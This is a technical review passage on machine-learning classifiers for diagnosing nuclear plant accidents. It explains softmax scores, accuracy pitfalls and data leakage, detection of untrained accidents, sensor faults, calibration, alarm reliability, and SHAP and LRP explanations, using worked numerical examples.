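Most recent designs combine these methods. When Fang and colleagues compared several combinations on the same data, the plain temporal convolutional network was 94.7 per cent accurate. Adding attention raised this to 98.0 per cent, and also adding a residual block, which is a pair of layers with a shortcut around them, raised it to 98.8. A GRU with the same two additions reached 98.5 per cent. Attention therefore improved accuracy the most, while using recurrence instead of convolution made little difference.

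### From raw outputs to a named accident

The last layer produces one number for each accident type. These raw outputs can be of any size, so the network converts them into scores with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the raw output for type i, k is the number of types and pᵢ is the resulting confidence score. Suppose that a network with three accident types produces the following outputs during a tube rupture:

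| Accident type | Raw output | Exponential | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.80 |
| LOCA | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.18 |
| Steam line break | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Sum | – | 68.4 | 1.00 |

The system would display "steam generator tube rupture", perhaps with the figure of 80 per cent beside it.

Only the differences between raw outputs affect the scores. Tube rupture's output is 1.5 higher than LOCA's, so its score is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as high, and adding 10 to all three outputs would change nothing. The scores for the three types always add up to 1, even in an accident that isn't on this network's list, such as a loss of feedwater. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that a classifier should be able to answer "don't know" in such cases.

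Softmax scores are also the basis of training. For each example, the computer calculates the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the score of the correct type:

loss = −ln(p of the correct type)

In the example, the accident is a tube rupture and the loss is 0.23. The loss would have been 1.73 if the accident had been a LOCA and 3.73 if it had been a steam line break, so a confident wrong answer produces the largest loss. The computer then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It pushes each raw output in proportion to the gap between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others. Here the gap is 0.20 for tube rupture, which it pushes up, and 0.18 for LOCA and 0.02 for steam line break, which it pushes down, so most of the correction separates tube rupture from LOCA, the two types that the network confuses.

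### How a high accuracy can hide a weak spot

Studies most often report accuracy, the share of diagnoses that are correct. Accuracy can be high even when the network does badly on one type of accident. A confusion matrix shows this by listing the real accidents in rows and the diagnoses in columns. The one below is for an invented test with 1,000 cases.

| Real condition | Diagnosed normal | Diagnosed LOCA | Diagnosed steam line break | Diagnosed tube rupture | Total |
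|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 398 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| LOCA | 0 | 295 | 0 | 5 | 300 |
| Steam line break | 0 | 1 | 249 | 0 | 250 |
| Tube rupture | 0 | 22 | 0 | 28 | 50 |

The correct diagnoses on the diagonal add up to 970, for an accuracy of 97 per cent. But the network misses almost half of the tube ruptures and calls them LOCAs. Two other measures, calculated separately for each accident type, expose the problem:

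- Recall is the share of real cases that the network recognises. For tube rupture it is 28 out of 50, or 56 per cent.
- Precision is the share of the network's announcements that are right. For tube rupture it is 28 out of 33, or 85 per cent.

An operator who sees "tube rupture" on the screen needs to know the precision, while a designer needs the recall to work out how many tube ruptures the model would miss. Many studies also report the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.67.

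*Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) used the NPPAD dataset to test a statistical method that separates accidents from normal operation but doesn't identify their type. The method flagged 96.6 per cent of the accident readings overall, and all of them for 14 of the 17 accident types. It flagged only 70.6 per cent for load rejection, in which the turbine suddenly loses its electrical load, because the plant's control system absorbs part of the disturbance and many of the readings stay close to normal.

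Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common each condition is in the test. More than 99.9 per cent of Ohemeng and Sheldon's test readings came from accidents, whereas a real plant runs normally almost all the time. They set their detector to falsely flag 1 per cent of normal readings. At one reading every ten seconds, a healthy plant would have about 86 flagged readings a day, and each would trigger an alert unless the system waited for several in a row.

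### What recent studies report

| Study | Plant | Conditions | Data | Accuracy | Time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uhrig | Watts Bar | 7 accidents | 27 readings | All 7 recognised | Within 2 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues | San Onofre | 10 events | 10 runs, 33 readings | All 10 recognised | From immediate to 62 seconds |
| Fang and colleagues | CPR1000 | 3 accidents and normal | 60 accident runs, 26 readings | 98.8% | – |
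| *Research on a Small Modular Reactor Fault Diagnosis System* | SMART | 5 faults and normal | 3,000 short windows, 6 readings | 95.7% | – |
| Ateya and Salman, as cited by Ohemeng and Sheldon | CPR1000 | – | PCTRAN runs | 99.9% at the end | 97.1% correct within 100 seconds |

The 98.8 per cent accuracy in Fang and colleagues' study is an average over all the test windows, most of which come from minutes after the break, when the symptoms are strong. The 1.2 per cent error rate could mean that the network is wrong for the first ten seconds of every accident, which would hardly matter, or that it gets nearly everything right except one small tube rupture, which it misidentifies for more than ten minutes. Their simpler networks did often mistake tube ruptures for LOCAs, and adding attention removed much of this confusion.

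Their figures also suggest that the network is worse at recognising normal operation than accidents. Accuracy barely reflects this because normal operation makes up only 6 per cent of the windows. The average recall, at 98.0 per cent, is lower than the accuracy. If this recall is a plain average over the four conditions, and the test has the same mix as the full data, the network recognised about 99 per cent of accident windows but mistook about one normal window in 20 for an accident.

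The way researchers divide their data can also inflate accuracy. Two 120-second windows that start one second apart share 119 seconds. If a random draw puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is tested on data very close to its training data. Putting all the windows from a run in the same set avoids this. Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) reached 99.6 per cent on simulated CPR1000 faults with a combined convolutional network and LSTM, but they divided their data by random sampling, so their result may not be better than Fang and colleagues' 98.8. Fang and colleagues describe using accuracy on the test data to choose their network's settings, which would make their figure somewhat too high.

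The SMART study's network uses much less data, only six readings over a few seconds. A convolutional network alone reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, an LSTM 90.8, the two combined 93.7, and the combination with attention 95.7. The gain from adding attention amounts to just 12 of the 600 test windows, and the study elsewhere gives the accuracy without attention as 91.0 per cent. The ranking agrees with Fang and colleagues' results, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

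The best SMART network recognised only about 90 per cent of LOCAs inside the containment and labelled another 6 per cent as LOCAs outside it. This error is serious because a leak outside the containment calls for a different response. The choice of sensors probably caused it. None of the six readings comes from the containment or a radiation monitor, and both leaks produce much the same readings on the reactor side.

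Ateya and Salman's network is the only recent one in the table with a figure for speed. According to Ohemeng and Sheldon, its accuracy was 97.1 per cent within 100 seconds of the fault and 99.88 per cent at the end. The early figure matters more to a crew with little time. SPAR-H's factors imply a rough limit on errors of 9 per cent for an accident with little time and 2 per cent for one with more time. The early error rate of 2.9 per cent meets only the first limit, but in the slower accident the crew could wait for the more accurate final diagnosis.

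## How the model goes wrong, and how sure it must be before operators act

Most accuracy figures for accident classifiers come from favourable tests. In these tests, the accident is one the network was trained to identify, nothing else has failed, every sensor works, and the test data come from the same simulator as the training data. A real accident may differ in any of these ways. The crew therefore needs to know how likely a diagnosis is to be right, and whether that is likely enough to justify the action they are considering.

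### Accidents missing from the list

When a classifier meets a type of accident that was not in its training data, it still labels it as one of the types that were. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, warn that the classifier's confidence score is often close to 100 per cent in such cases. Training only sets boundaries between the accident types in the data, so a new type can be unlike every training example and still get a high score because it falls far to one side of a boundary.

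One remedy is a second network that checks whether the readings resemble its training data. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation*, use an LSTM to name the accident and an autoencoder for this check. The autoencoder compresses the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. It is accurate for accidents like those in its training data, so a large error suggests a new kind of accident. The system then reports an untrained event instead of a diagnosis.

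In a 2019 conference paper, *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, Yang and Kim trained the networks on 40 simulated LOCAs and 12 tube ruptures, and set the threshold at the largest rebuilding error in training. In a test LOCA, the error stayed below the threshold. In a steam line break, which the training data did not include, it rose above the threshold only in the later part of the run. Two test runs can't show how often the method works. The threshold also depends on the worst-fitting training example, so a single odd training run could make the system less sensitive.

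Kim, Chae and Koo use a method called OpenMax, which needs no second network. For each accident type, it stores the average raw outputs of the correct diagnoses in training and how far they usually stray from that average. It then rates how unusual a new set of outputs is for each type, from 0 (typical) to 1 (very unusual), and moves that share of each output to an extra class for untrained accidents:

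new output for type i = (1 − wᵢ) × zᵢ

output for "untrained" = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here zᵢ is the raw output and wᵢ is the rating. In the earlier softmax example, the raw outputs were 4.0 for tube rupture, 2.5 for LOCA and 0.5 for steam line break, and tube rupture scored 0.80. If the ratings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the three outputs shrink to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25, and the untrained class receives 5.85, which gives it a softmax score of 0.99.

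Kim, Chae and Koo left each of these three accident types out of the training data in turn. OpenMax flagged every LOCA and tube rupture they left out. For steam line breaks, the result depended on the activation function, the curve that each node applies to its sum. With three common curves, OpenMax flagged 99, 89 and 38 per cent of the breaks, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also chose OpenMax's main setting by comparing results on tests that included the left-out accident. A designer can't do that for an accident nobody has thought of, so the researchers suggest using known accident types as stand-ins.

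*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (Aseeri, 2026) reports the newest and largest of these tests, which used the NPPAD dataset. Aseeri's network turns each five-minute window of readings into a point and is trained to place points from the same accident type close together. If a new point lies too far from its nearest neighbours in the training data, the system rejects the accident as unknown.

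Aseeri sets the limit with a technique called conformal prediction. The system processes 142 further runs of known accidents and ranks them by their largest distance. To reject at most 5 per cent of known accidents, the basic method takes the 136th of these 142 distances as the limit. Aseeri then adds a safety margin, and the system wrongly rejected 3.8 per cent of known accidents in the tests. Its success with unknown accidents varied widely:

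| Accident withheld from training | Share flagged as unknown |
|---|---|
| Control rod withdrawal, control rod insertion, load rejection, letdown line break | About 100% each |
| Moderator dilution | 9% |
| LOCA, tube rupture, feedwater line break (withheld in separate tests) | About 100% each |
| Steam line break (withheld in a separate test) | 36% |

In a moderator dilution, water with too little boron slowly enters the reactor. Because boron absorbs neutrons, the reaction speeds up, but the readings change too gradually for the system to detect. Aseeri attributes the poor result for steam line breaks to their resemblance to other accidents, especially tube ruptures. Kim, Chae and Koo used a different simulator and method, and also had the most trouble with steam line breaks. Accidents that resemble a known type are the hardest to flag as unknown, and crews are also most likely to misdiagnose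 them.

Conformal prediction limits how often the system rejects known accidents, but does not guarantee how many unknown ones it catches. When Aseeri lowered the target for false rejections to 1 per cent, the safety margin required about 222 calibration runs. With only 142, the system rejected nothing. Without the margin, it caught 63 per cent of the unknown accidents. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that rejecting a known condition adds to operators' workload, while accepting an unknown one can lead them to a wrong decision.

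The warning also comes late. Aseeri's system typically took 290 seconds to reject an unknown accident, because it first had to collect a full window of data. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut safety injection about 270 seconds after the relief valve opened.

### Several faults at once

The Three Mile Island accident combined a stuck valve with blocked emergency feedwater. Softmax handles such combinations badly because the scores for all the faults on its list must add up to 1. If two faults are present and both have a raw output of 3.0, neither can score above 0.5.

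*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025), a study of bearing faults in rotating machines, recommends a separate yes-or-no output for each fault. The usual formula for each output is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which gives both faults in the example a score of 0.95. The alternative is to add a class for every combination of faults, but NPPAD's 17 faults would make 136 pairs, each of which researchers would have to simulate at several severities.

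Separate outputs let a network report two faults, but it may still fail to recognise both, because one fault can hide the symptoms of another. A tube rupture raises the water level in the damaged steam generator, while a loss of feedwater lowers the level in all of them. A network trained only on each accident separately may miss the rupture when both happen at once. The training data would therefore need some combinations, chosen by how much the accidents mask each other's symptoms. Vieira and colleagues' results for bearings can't show how well this would work in a reactor.

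### Faulty sensors

A broken sensor can cause a neural network to misdiagnose an accident it would otherwise identify correctly. Choi and Lee tested this with a GRU that used 41 readings to distinguish nine accident types. With working sensors, it diagnosed all 453 test accidents correctly. Choi and Lee then made one of seven important sensors drift up or down, or stick at zero, from the first second of the data.

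| Faulty sensor | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.5% |
| Flow from a steam generator to a coolant pump | 93.2% |
| Pressuriser pressure | 93.0% |
| Steam generator level | 87.6% |
| Cold-leg temperature | 83.1% |
| Containment pressure | 68.7% |
| Steam-side radiation | 60.0% |

The average over the seven sensors was 82.7 per cent. Choi and Lee explain the worst result by saying that steam-side radiation is important for telling tube ruptures from LOCAs. But only 8 per cent of the test accidents were tube ruptures, and the network failed in 40 per cent of cases, so at least four-fifths of the failures were in other accidents. Presumably the false radiation signal made some of these look like tube ruptures.

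Their remedy uses another network to check whether each sensor is consistent with the rest. The system discards any sensor that fails and estimates the missing reading. Missforest, which predicts the reading from the other sensors by averaging many decision trees, restored accuracy to 100 per cent. A modified GRU that gradually moves the last good value towards the sensor's average reached 96.8 per cent.

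Missforest's success shows that the other 40 readings contained enough information to identify every accident. The original network relied too heavily on one sensor, and training it with some readings missing might have prevented this.

Missforest takes about 9 seconds, which Choi and Lee consider a possible drawback in an emergency. Detecting the faulty sensor takes much longer, averaging 140 seconds in their earlier work. They score diagnoses only from 200 seconds onwards, so a wrong accident type could be on the screen for the first two or three minutes without affecting the result. They also tested only one faulty sensor at a time.

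In *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to handle bad data. They simulated 356 LOCAs in the HPR1000, a Chinese reactor, added noise to the readings and blanked out up to 40 per cent of them. An autoencoder learned to restore the original data, and a simpler model then used the autoencoder's compressed version of the data to tell whether the break was in the hot leg or the cold leg. The best combination had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the best network that worked directly on the damaged data.

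Li and colleagues tested all the models on the 356 accidents used to train them, with fresh noise and new gaps in the data. They argue that this is a valid test because the exact data were new. The results show that the autoencoder can recognise a familiar accident in damaged data, but not how well it would diagnose a break of a new size. The comparison between models is more informative because they were all trained on the accidents used in the test.

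These methods work best when a sensor is clearly wrong. *MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors* notes that noise and normal fluctuations easily hide slow drift. Ohemeng and Sheldon tested their accident detector on readings made to drift by half a standard deviation, to imitate a cyberattack. The detector flagged 1.5 per cent of them, hardly more than its false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

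### From the simulator to the plant

A simulator simplifies the plant, and a network can learn the simplifications along with the physics. Choi and Lee describe the Compact Nuclear Simulator as a one-dimensional model that cannot reproduce everything that happens in an accident. A real plant also changes as it ages and as technicians recalibrate its instruments.

Operators' actions also change the readings. Choi and Lee's simulated accidents include no such actions, but a real crew soon starts to adjust pumps and close valves. The readings then follow a course the network was never trained on, possibly because the crew acted on the network's diagnosis.

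It is unclear how much less accurate the networks would be in a real plant. Yang and Kim, Kim, Chae and Koo, Choi and Lee, and Aseeri each trained and tested their networks on data from a single simulator, so their results don't measure this. The nearest evidence is in *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model* (Lee, 2020), which describes a network trained to estimate fuel temperatures in an American experimental reactor after a pump failure. The network still worked when the pumps ran up to 20 per cent outside the range in its training data, but its estimates were poor beyond that. Lee's test data were also simulated, and a real plant could differ from a simulator in ways other than pump speed.

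The difference also weakens Aseeri's limit on false rejections, which assumes that future accidents come from the same source as the calibration runs. Aseeri says that sensor drift, ageing or operator actions could make the limit too optimistic, and recommends recalibrating regularly with recent runs that represent the plant. For accidents, those runs would again have to come from a simulator. Plant data could at least show how often the system raises false alarms in normal operation and after ordinary trips.

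### Early readings that fit two accidents

In the first minute or so, a small LOCA and a tube rupture can look the same because the readings that distinguish them may arrive late. More training can't help if the difference is not yet in the data. Until it is, the best option is for the network to give both accidents a substantial score and for the display to show both.

Some apparent confusion between classes is harmless. Choi and Lee's network gave unstable scores for LOCAs close to the break size that separates the "small/medium" class from the "large" one. The crew goes to E-1 in either case under the Westinghouse procedure, so a designer could merge the two classes.

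An ambiguous accident calls for a different response from an unknown one. If the readings fit two accidents, waiting will probably settle the matter. If the accident is missing from the training data, waiting may not help, and the crew should ignore the model. A single confidence score can't separate these situations, but several versions of the network can. Suppose two versions produce these scores:

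| Situation | First version | Second version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous readings | LOCA 0.50, tube rupture 0.50 | LOCA 0.50, tube rupture 0.50 | 0.50 each |
| Unfamiliar accident | LOCA 0.99, tube rupture 0.01 | LOCA 0.01, tube rupture 0.99 | 0.50 each |

The averages are the same, and so is their entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, which is 1 bit in both cases. Mutual information measures the disagreement between the versions:

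mutual information = entropy of the average scores − average entropy of each version's scores

It is 0 for the ambiguous readings and 0.92 bits for the unfamiliar accident. Researchers often get the different versions by training several networks or by randomly switching off some of a network's nodes.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection*, Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024) apply entropy and mutual information to a related problem, recognising when an operator has made a mistake. They use data from a physical test bed, not a simulator. They combine the two measures with relevance scores, which indicate how much each reading contributed, to find which readings make the model accurate and which make it uncertain. They conclude that this could help explain errors to operators, but they did not measure this benefit.

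All the versions may have learned from the same data and make the same mistake, so disagreement between them does not catch every error. Aseeri tried using the entropy of a network with randomly switched-off nodes to detect unknown accidents, but it separated them from known ones less well than distance from the training data did.

### How shared data inflate accuracy

These weaknesses are easy to miss when the test data are too similar to the training data. Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test cases that would not be available in real use. In accident diagnosis, the usual cause is randomly splitting overlapping time windows between the training and test sets.

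The overlap is large in Kim, Chae and Koo's data, where 81 combinations of accident type, break size and location produced 2,511 five-minute windows. The windows start 10 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 290 of their 300 seconds. They used 70 per cent of the windows for training and do not mention keeping windows from the same run together. If they divided the windows purely at random, about nine in ten test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network could then score well by memorising individual runs, which may partly explain its 100 per cent accuracy on the trained accident types. The results for left-out accidents are more trustworthy because the training data contained no windows from those accidents.

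Vieira and colleagues show how much data leakage can inflate measured accuracy, although they studied bearings, not reactors. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when researchers stopped using data from the same bearing for both training and testing. Part of that drop could have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. The model still did worse on bearings that were not in its training data. They also checked 18 bearing studies published in 2025 and found leakage in most of them.

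Aseeri avoided this kind of leakage by keeping whole runs together. Still, a test may be easy if the simulated accidents differ only slightly. A network trained on breaks of 15 and 25 cm² will probably recognise one of 20 cm². Testing it on a range of break sizes left out of training would be harder, and testing it on data from another simulator would be harder still.

### What a confidence score should mean

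A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the diagnoses with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) warns that staff may act on a wrong diagnosis because its score is high, or dismiss a correct one because its score is low.

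To check calibration, researchers sort the diagnoses into groups by score and compare the average score of each group with the share that was correct. The figures below are invented:

| Score | Diagnoses | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each group. For this network, which is overconfident in every group, it is 0.7 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.07.

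The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same number, T, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the outputs of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 become 2.0, 1.25 and 0.25, and the score for tube rupture falls from 0.80 to 0.61. The order of the accident types stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on data not used for training or the final test.

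Calibration holds only for conditions like those in the data used to set T. If that data includes no unknown accidents or faulty sensors, the scores can still be far too high when an unknown accident happens or a sensor fails. If most of the data comes from late in the accident, when the symptoms are clear, the scores may be too high in the first minute. A designer could check the early windows separately and use a different T for them.

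### Why a good alarm can be wrong half the time

The scores also depend on how common each accident is. Suppose that 1 reactor trip in 100 is a tube rupture, and that a model detects 99 per cent of tube ruptures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other trips. In 10,000 trips:

| | Trips | Tube rupture alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture | 100 | 99 |
| Anything else | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 198 |

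Only half of the alarms are real, although the model is right in 99 per cent of all trips. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

probability that an alarm is real = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

The share of tube rupture alarms that are real depends on the model's detection rate, its false alarm rate and the share of trips that are tube ruptures. With the same detection and false alarm rates, 92 per cent of alarms would be real if 1 trip in 10 were a tube rupture, but only 9 per cent if it were 1 in 1,000.

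Training data usually contain a far higher proportion of accidents than real plant operation does. In Choi and Lee's training set, 48 per cent of the runs were LOCAs, 8 per cent were tube ruptures and only 7 per cent were the pump and protection system failures that represent ordinary trips. A network that is calibrated on such a mixture can still be overconfident in a plant. For example, if it learned from equal numbers of tube ruptures and other trips, but only 1 trip in 100 at the plant is a tube rupture, a calibrated score of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of only 0.50. Designers can adjust the scores to realistic accident frequencies, but those frequencies are uncertain for rare accidents.

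A second piece of evidence can quickly settle whether an alarm is real. Suppose an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and the crew then finds a sign that is ten times as likely in a tube rupture as in other trips. The chance rises to 91 per cent, but only if the sign is independent of the alarm. If the network has already used the steam-side radiation monitor, checking it again adds little, whereas a laboratory sample from the steam generator would be new evidence.

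### When to act

A 50 per cent chance of a tube rupture can be enough for one action and far too little for another. Let p be the probability that the accident is real, B the harm that the action prevents if it is, and C the harm that the action causes if it isn't. Acting is better than not acting if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the crew should act when:

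p > C / (B + C)

The next table compares two actions, with harm in arbitrary units. The first could be a minor precaution, such as sending someone to sample the steam generators. The second could be stopping safety injection early, which helps in a tube rupture but can uncover the core in a LOCA.

| | C = 1, B = 4 | C = 9, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the probability exceeds | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average result of acting at 50% | Gain of 1.5 | Loss of 4 |
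| Accident in 1 trip in 10 (alarm 92% reliable) | Act | Act |
| Accident in 1 trip in 100 (alarm 50% reliable) | Act | Don't act |
| Accident in 1 trip in 1,000 (alarm 9% reliable) | Don't act | Don't act |

The rule leaves out a third option, waiting for more evidence. Waiting makes sense if the readings will soon become clearer and the delay does little harm. A crew could take the low-risk precaution at 50 per cent confidence and put off the risky action until the sample confirms the rupture.

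Operators can't work out B and C during an accident, so designers and procedure writers would have to set the threshold for each action in advance. The harms are hard to quantify, but the thresholds show where calibration matters most. If the display shows 0.92 when the true probability is 0.80, the low-risk precaution is still right, but the risky action looks justified even though on average it does more harm than good.

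## How explanations of a diagnosis are computed and checked

A diagnosis and a confidence score do not show the crew which readings the diagnosis depends on. One faulty radiation monitor was enough to make Choi and Lee's network misdiagnose many accidents. A crew that knew a diagnosis depended mainly on that monitor could check it first. Most explanation methods therefore score each reading by its contribution to the diagnosis. The nuclear studies repeatedly use two of these methods, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. SHAP measures how the network's output changes as readings become available, without using the network's internal weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the output back through those weights.

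### Sharing out the score

In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a joint profit among partners who contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the same idea to divide the model's output among the readings.

Suppose that a network gives tube rupture a score of 0.2 when it has neither the pressure nor the steam-side radiation, 0.3 with pressure alone, 0.6 with radiation alone and 0.9 with both. What each reading adds depends on which one comes first:

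| Order | Pressure adds | Radiation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Radiation first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two averages are the Shapley values. Added to the starting score of 0.2, they give the final score of 0.9. The readings add 0.1 and 0.4 on their own but 0.7 together, and the method splits the extra 0.2 equally between them.

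With more readings, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of readings, S is a set of readings without reading i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when the network has only the readings in S. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the readings in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the output among the readings that meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing reading gets zero, and a reading's share never falls when the model changes so that the reading contributes more.

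Ten readings give 1,024 possible sets, and the 26 readings in Fang and colleagues' system would give about 67 million. Programs therefore estimate each reading's contribution from a sample of the sets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates all the contributions at once with a single weighted regression.

Defining a missing reading is a harder problem, because a network trained on 26 readings can't run on two. The program fills the gaps with values from other recorded data and averages the results. It usually picks these values as if the readings were independent, but in a plant they are physically linked. The program may therefore combine hot liquid coolant with a pressure at which the coolant would have boiled. The training data included no such states, so the network's output for them means little.

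Filling the gaps with values that fit the known readings avoids impossible states, but it can also give credit to readings the network doesn't use. Suppose a plant has two identical pressure gauges, and the network uses only the first. Its score is 0.2 without the pressure reading and 0.8 with it. If the program treats the gauges as independent, it credits the first with the full 0.6 difference and the second with nothing. If it fills the gaps consistently, it credits each with 0.3, because either reading can be inferred from the other. An operator who wants to know which gauge to check needs the explanation that treats the gauges as independent.

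The result also depends on the data used for comparison. In a linear model, a reading's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average in the comparison data. If those data come mostly from accidents and have an average pressure of 10 MPa, a reading of 10 MPa contributes nothing, although it is far below the normal 15.5 MPa. To see what has changed, a crew needs a comparison with data from normal operation.

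### Tracing the output backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed the second method for image recognition. It starts with the network's output for the chosen class and passes it back one layer at a time. Each node divides its relevance among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

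relevance passed from node k to node i = Rₖ × (aᵢ × wᵢₖ) / Σ (aₕ × wₕₖ)

Rₖ is the relevance of node k, aᵢ is the output of node i, and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection between them. The sum covers all the nodes that feed node k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the readings add up to the original output. Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator so that it can't be zero.

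In the earlier softmax example, the raw output for tube rupture was 4.0. Suppose that two nodes supplied 3.0 and 1.0 of it, and that both received their input from radiation and pressure:

| | Radiation | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the first node | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Its relevance, divided | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Input to the second node | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Its relevance, divided | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
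| Relevance score | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Pressure scores slightly higher than radiation. A common variant counts only the positive inputs, so the second node passes its whole relevance of 1.0 to pressure and none to radiation. Radiation then scores 2.4 and pressure 1.6, which reverses the ranking. Both rules preserve the total relevance, but Bach and colleagues point out that this requirement does not determine a single explanation, and that some rules that meet it give no meaningful explanation.

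The method suits a display that updates every second because it needs only one pass back through the network, while SHAP may need thousands of runs. However, under either rule, it assigns no relevance to an input of zero, which with minimum-to-maximum scaling is the lowest value in the data. If reactor pressure collapses to that minimum in a large LOCA, the method assigns pressure no relevance, even though the collapse is the clearest sign of the accident.

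Different methods can also give different explanations of the same diagnosis. The 2026 study *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* compared SHAP with integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each input as it moves from a reference value to its actual value. Both methods identified the same three variables for one cooling water fault, but their top two variables for another fault were entirely different. The study suggests that SHAP may be more informative because its variables deviated further during that fault. However, a large deviation doesn't show that the classifier used that variable.

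### A ranking and its physical reading

Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, applied SHAP to a network that sorts LOCAs into small, medium and large and predicts the fuel cladding's peak temperature. They took 44,639 snapshots from the open PCTRAN data, with breaks from 1 to 100 per cent of full size. The network's ten inputs are reactor power, steam generator pressure, pressuriser level, coolant pressure, flow and volume, three coolant temperatures, and the heat that one steam generator removes.

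Two designs were compared. In the "integrated" design, one network determines the break size and passes it to a second, which predicts the temperature. In the "combined" design, a single network does both at once.

| | Integrated | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for break size | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Medium LOCAs called large | 163 | 206 |
| Average temperature error | 5.5°C | 8.2°C |

Najar and Wang chose the combined design for the explanations because it is smaller and faster. Its reported accuracy may be too high, since they split individual snapshots between training and test data and do not mention keeping snapshots from the same run together. The confusion between medium and large breaks matters little, since both lead the crew to procedure E-1. A larger limitation is that the network was trained only on LOCAs, so its explanations can't show which readings would distinguish a LOCA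 from a tube rupture.

Steam generator pressure ranked first for both break size and cladding temperature. For break size, the volume, pressure and average temperature of the reactor coolant followed, with similar scores. Najar and Wang say the top ranking makes engineering sense because, when coolant escapes, the steam side removes less heat and steam generator pressure rises significantly.

This explanation has the physics partly backwards. If less heat reaches the steam generators, they produce less steam, and their pressure tends to fall. The pressure does rise after a trip, but mainly because the turbine stops taking steam, which also happens in an ordinary trip. Steam generator pressure could still indicate the size of the break. In a small LOCA, hot coolant keeps heating the steam generators, so their pressure stays high. In a large one, the reactor side soon becomes colder than the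 steam side, so heat flows from the steam generators back into the coolant and their pressure falls. The network may therefore be using a valid signal, even though Najar and Wang's explanation for it is unsound. Plotting the contribution of this pressure against its value would help check this, because low pressure should push the network towards "large".

Their interpretation of the temperature prediction also fits the ranking poorly. They credit its accuracy to the network's reliance on coolant temperatures, but these rank second to fourth, behind steam generator pressure. One can easily find a physical explanation for almost any ranking of ten closely linked readings, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

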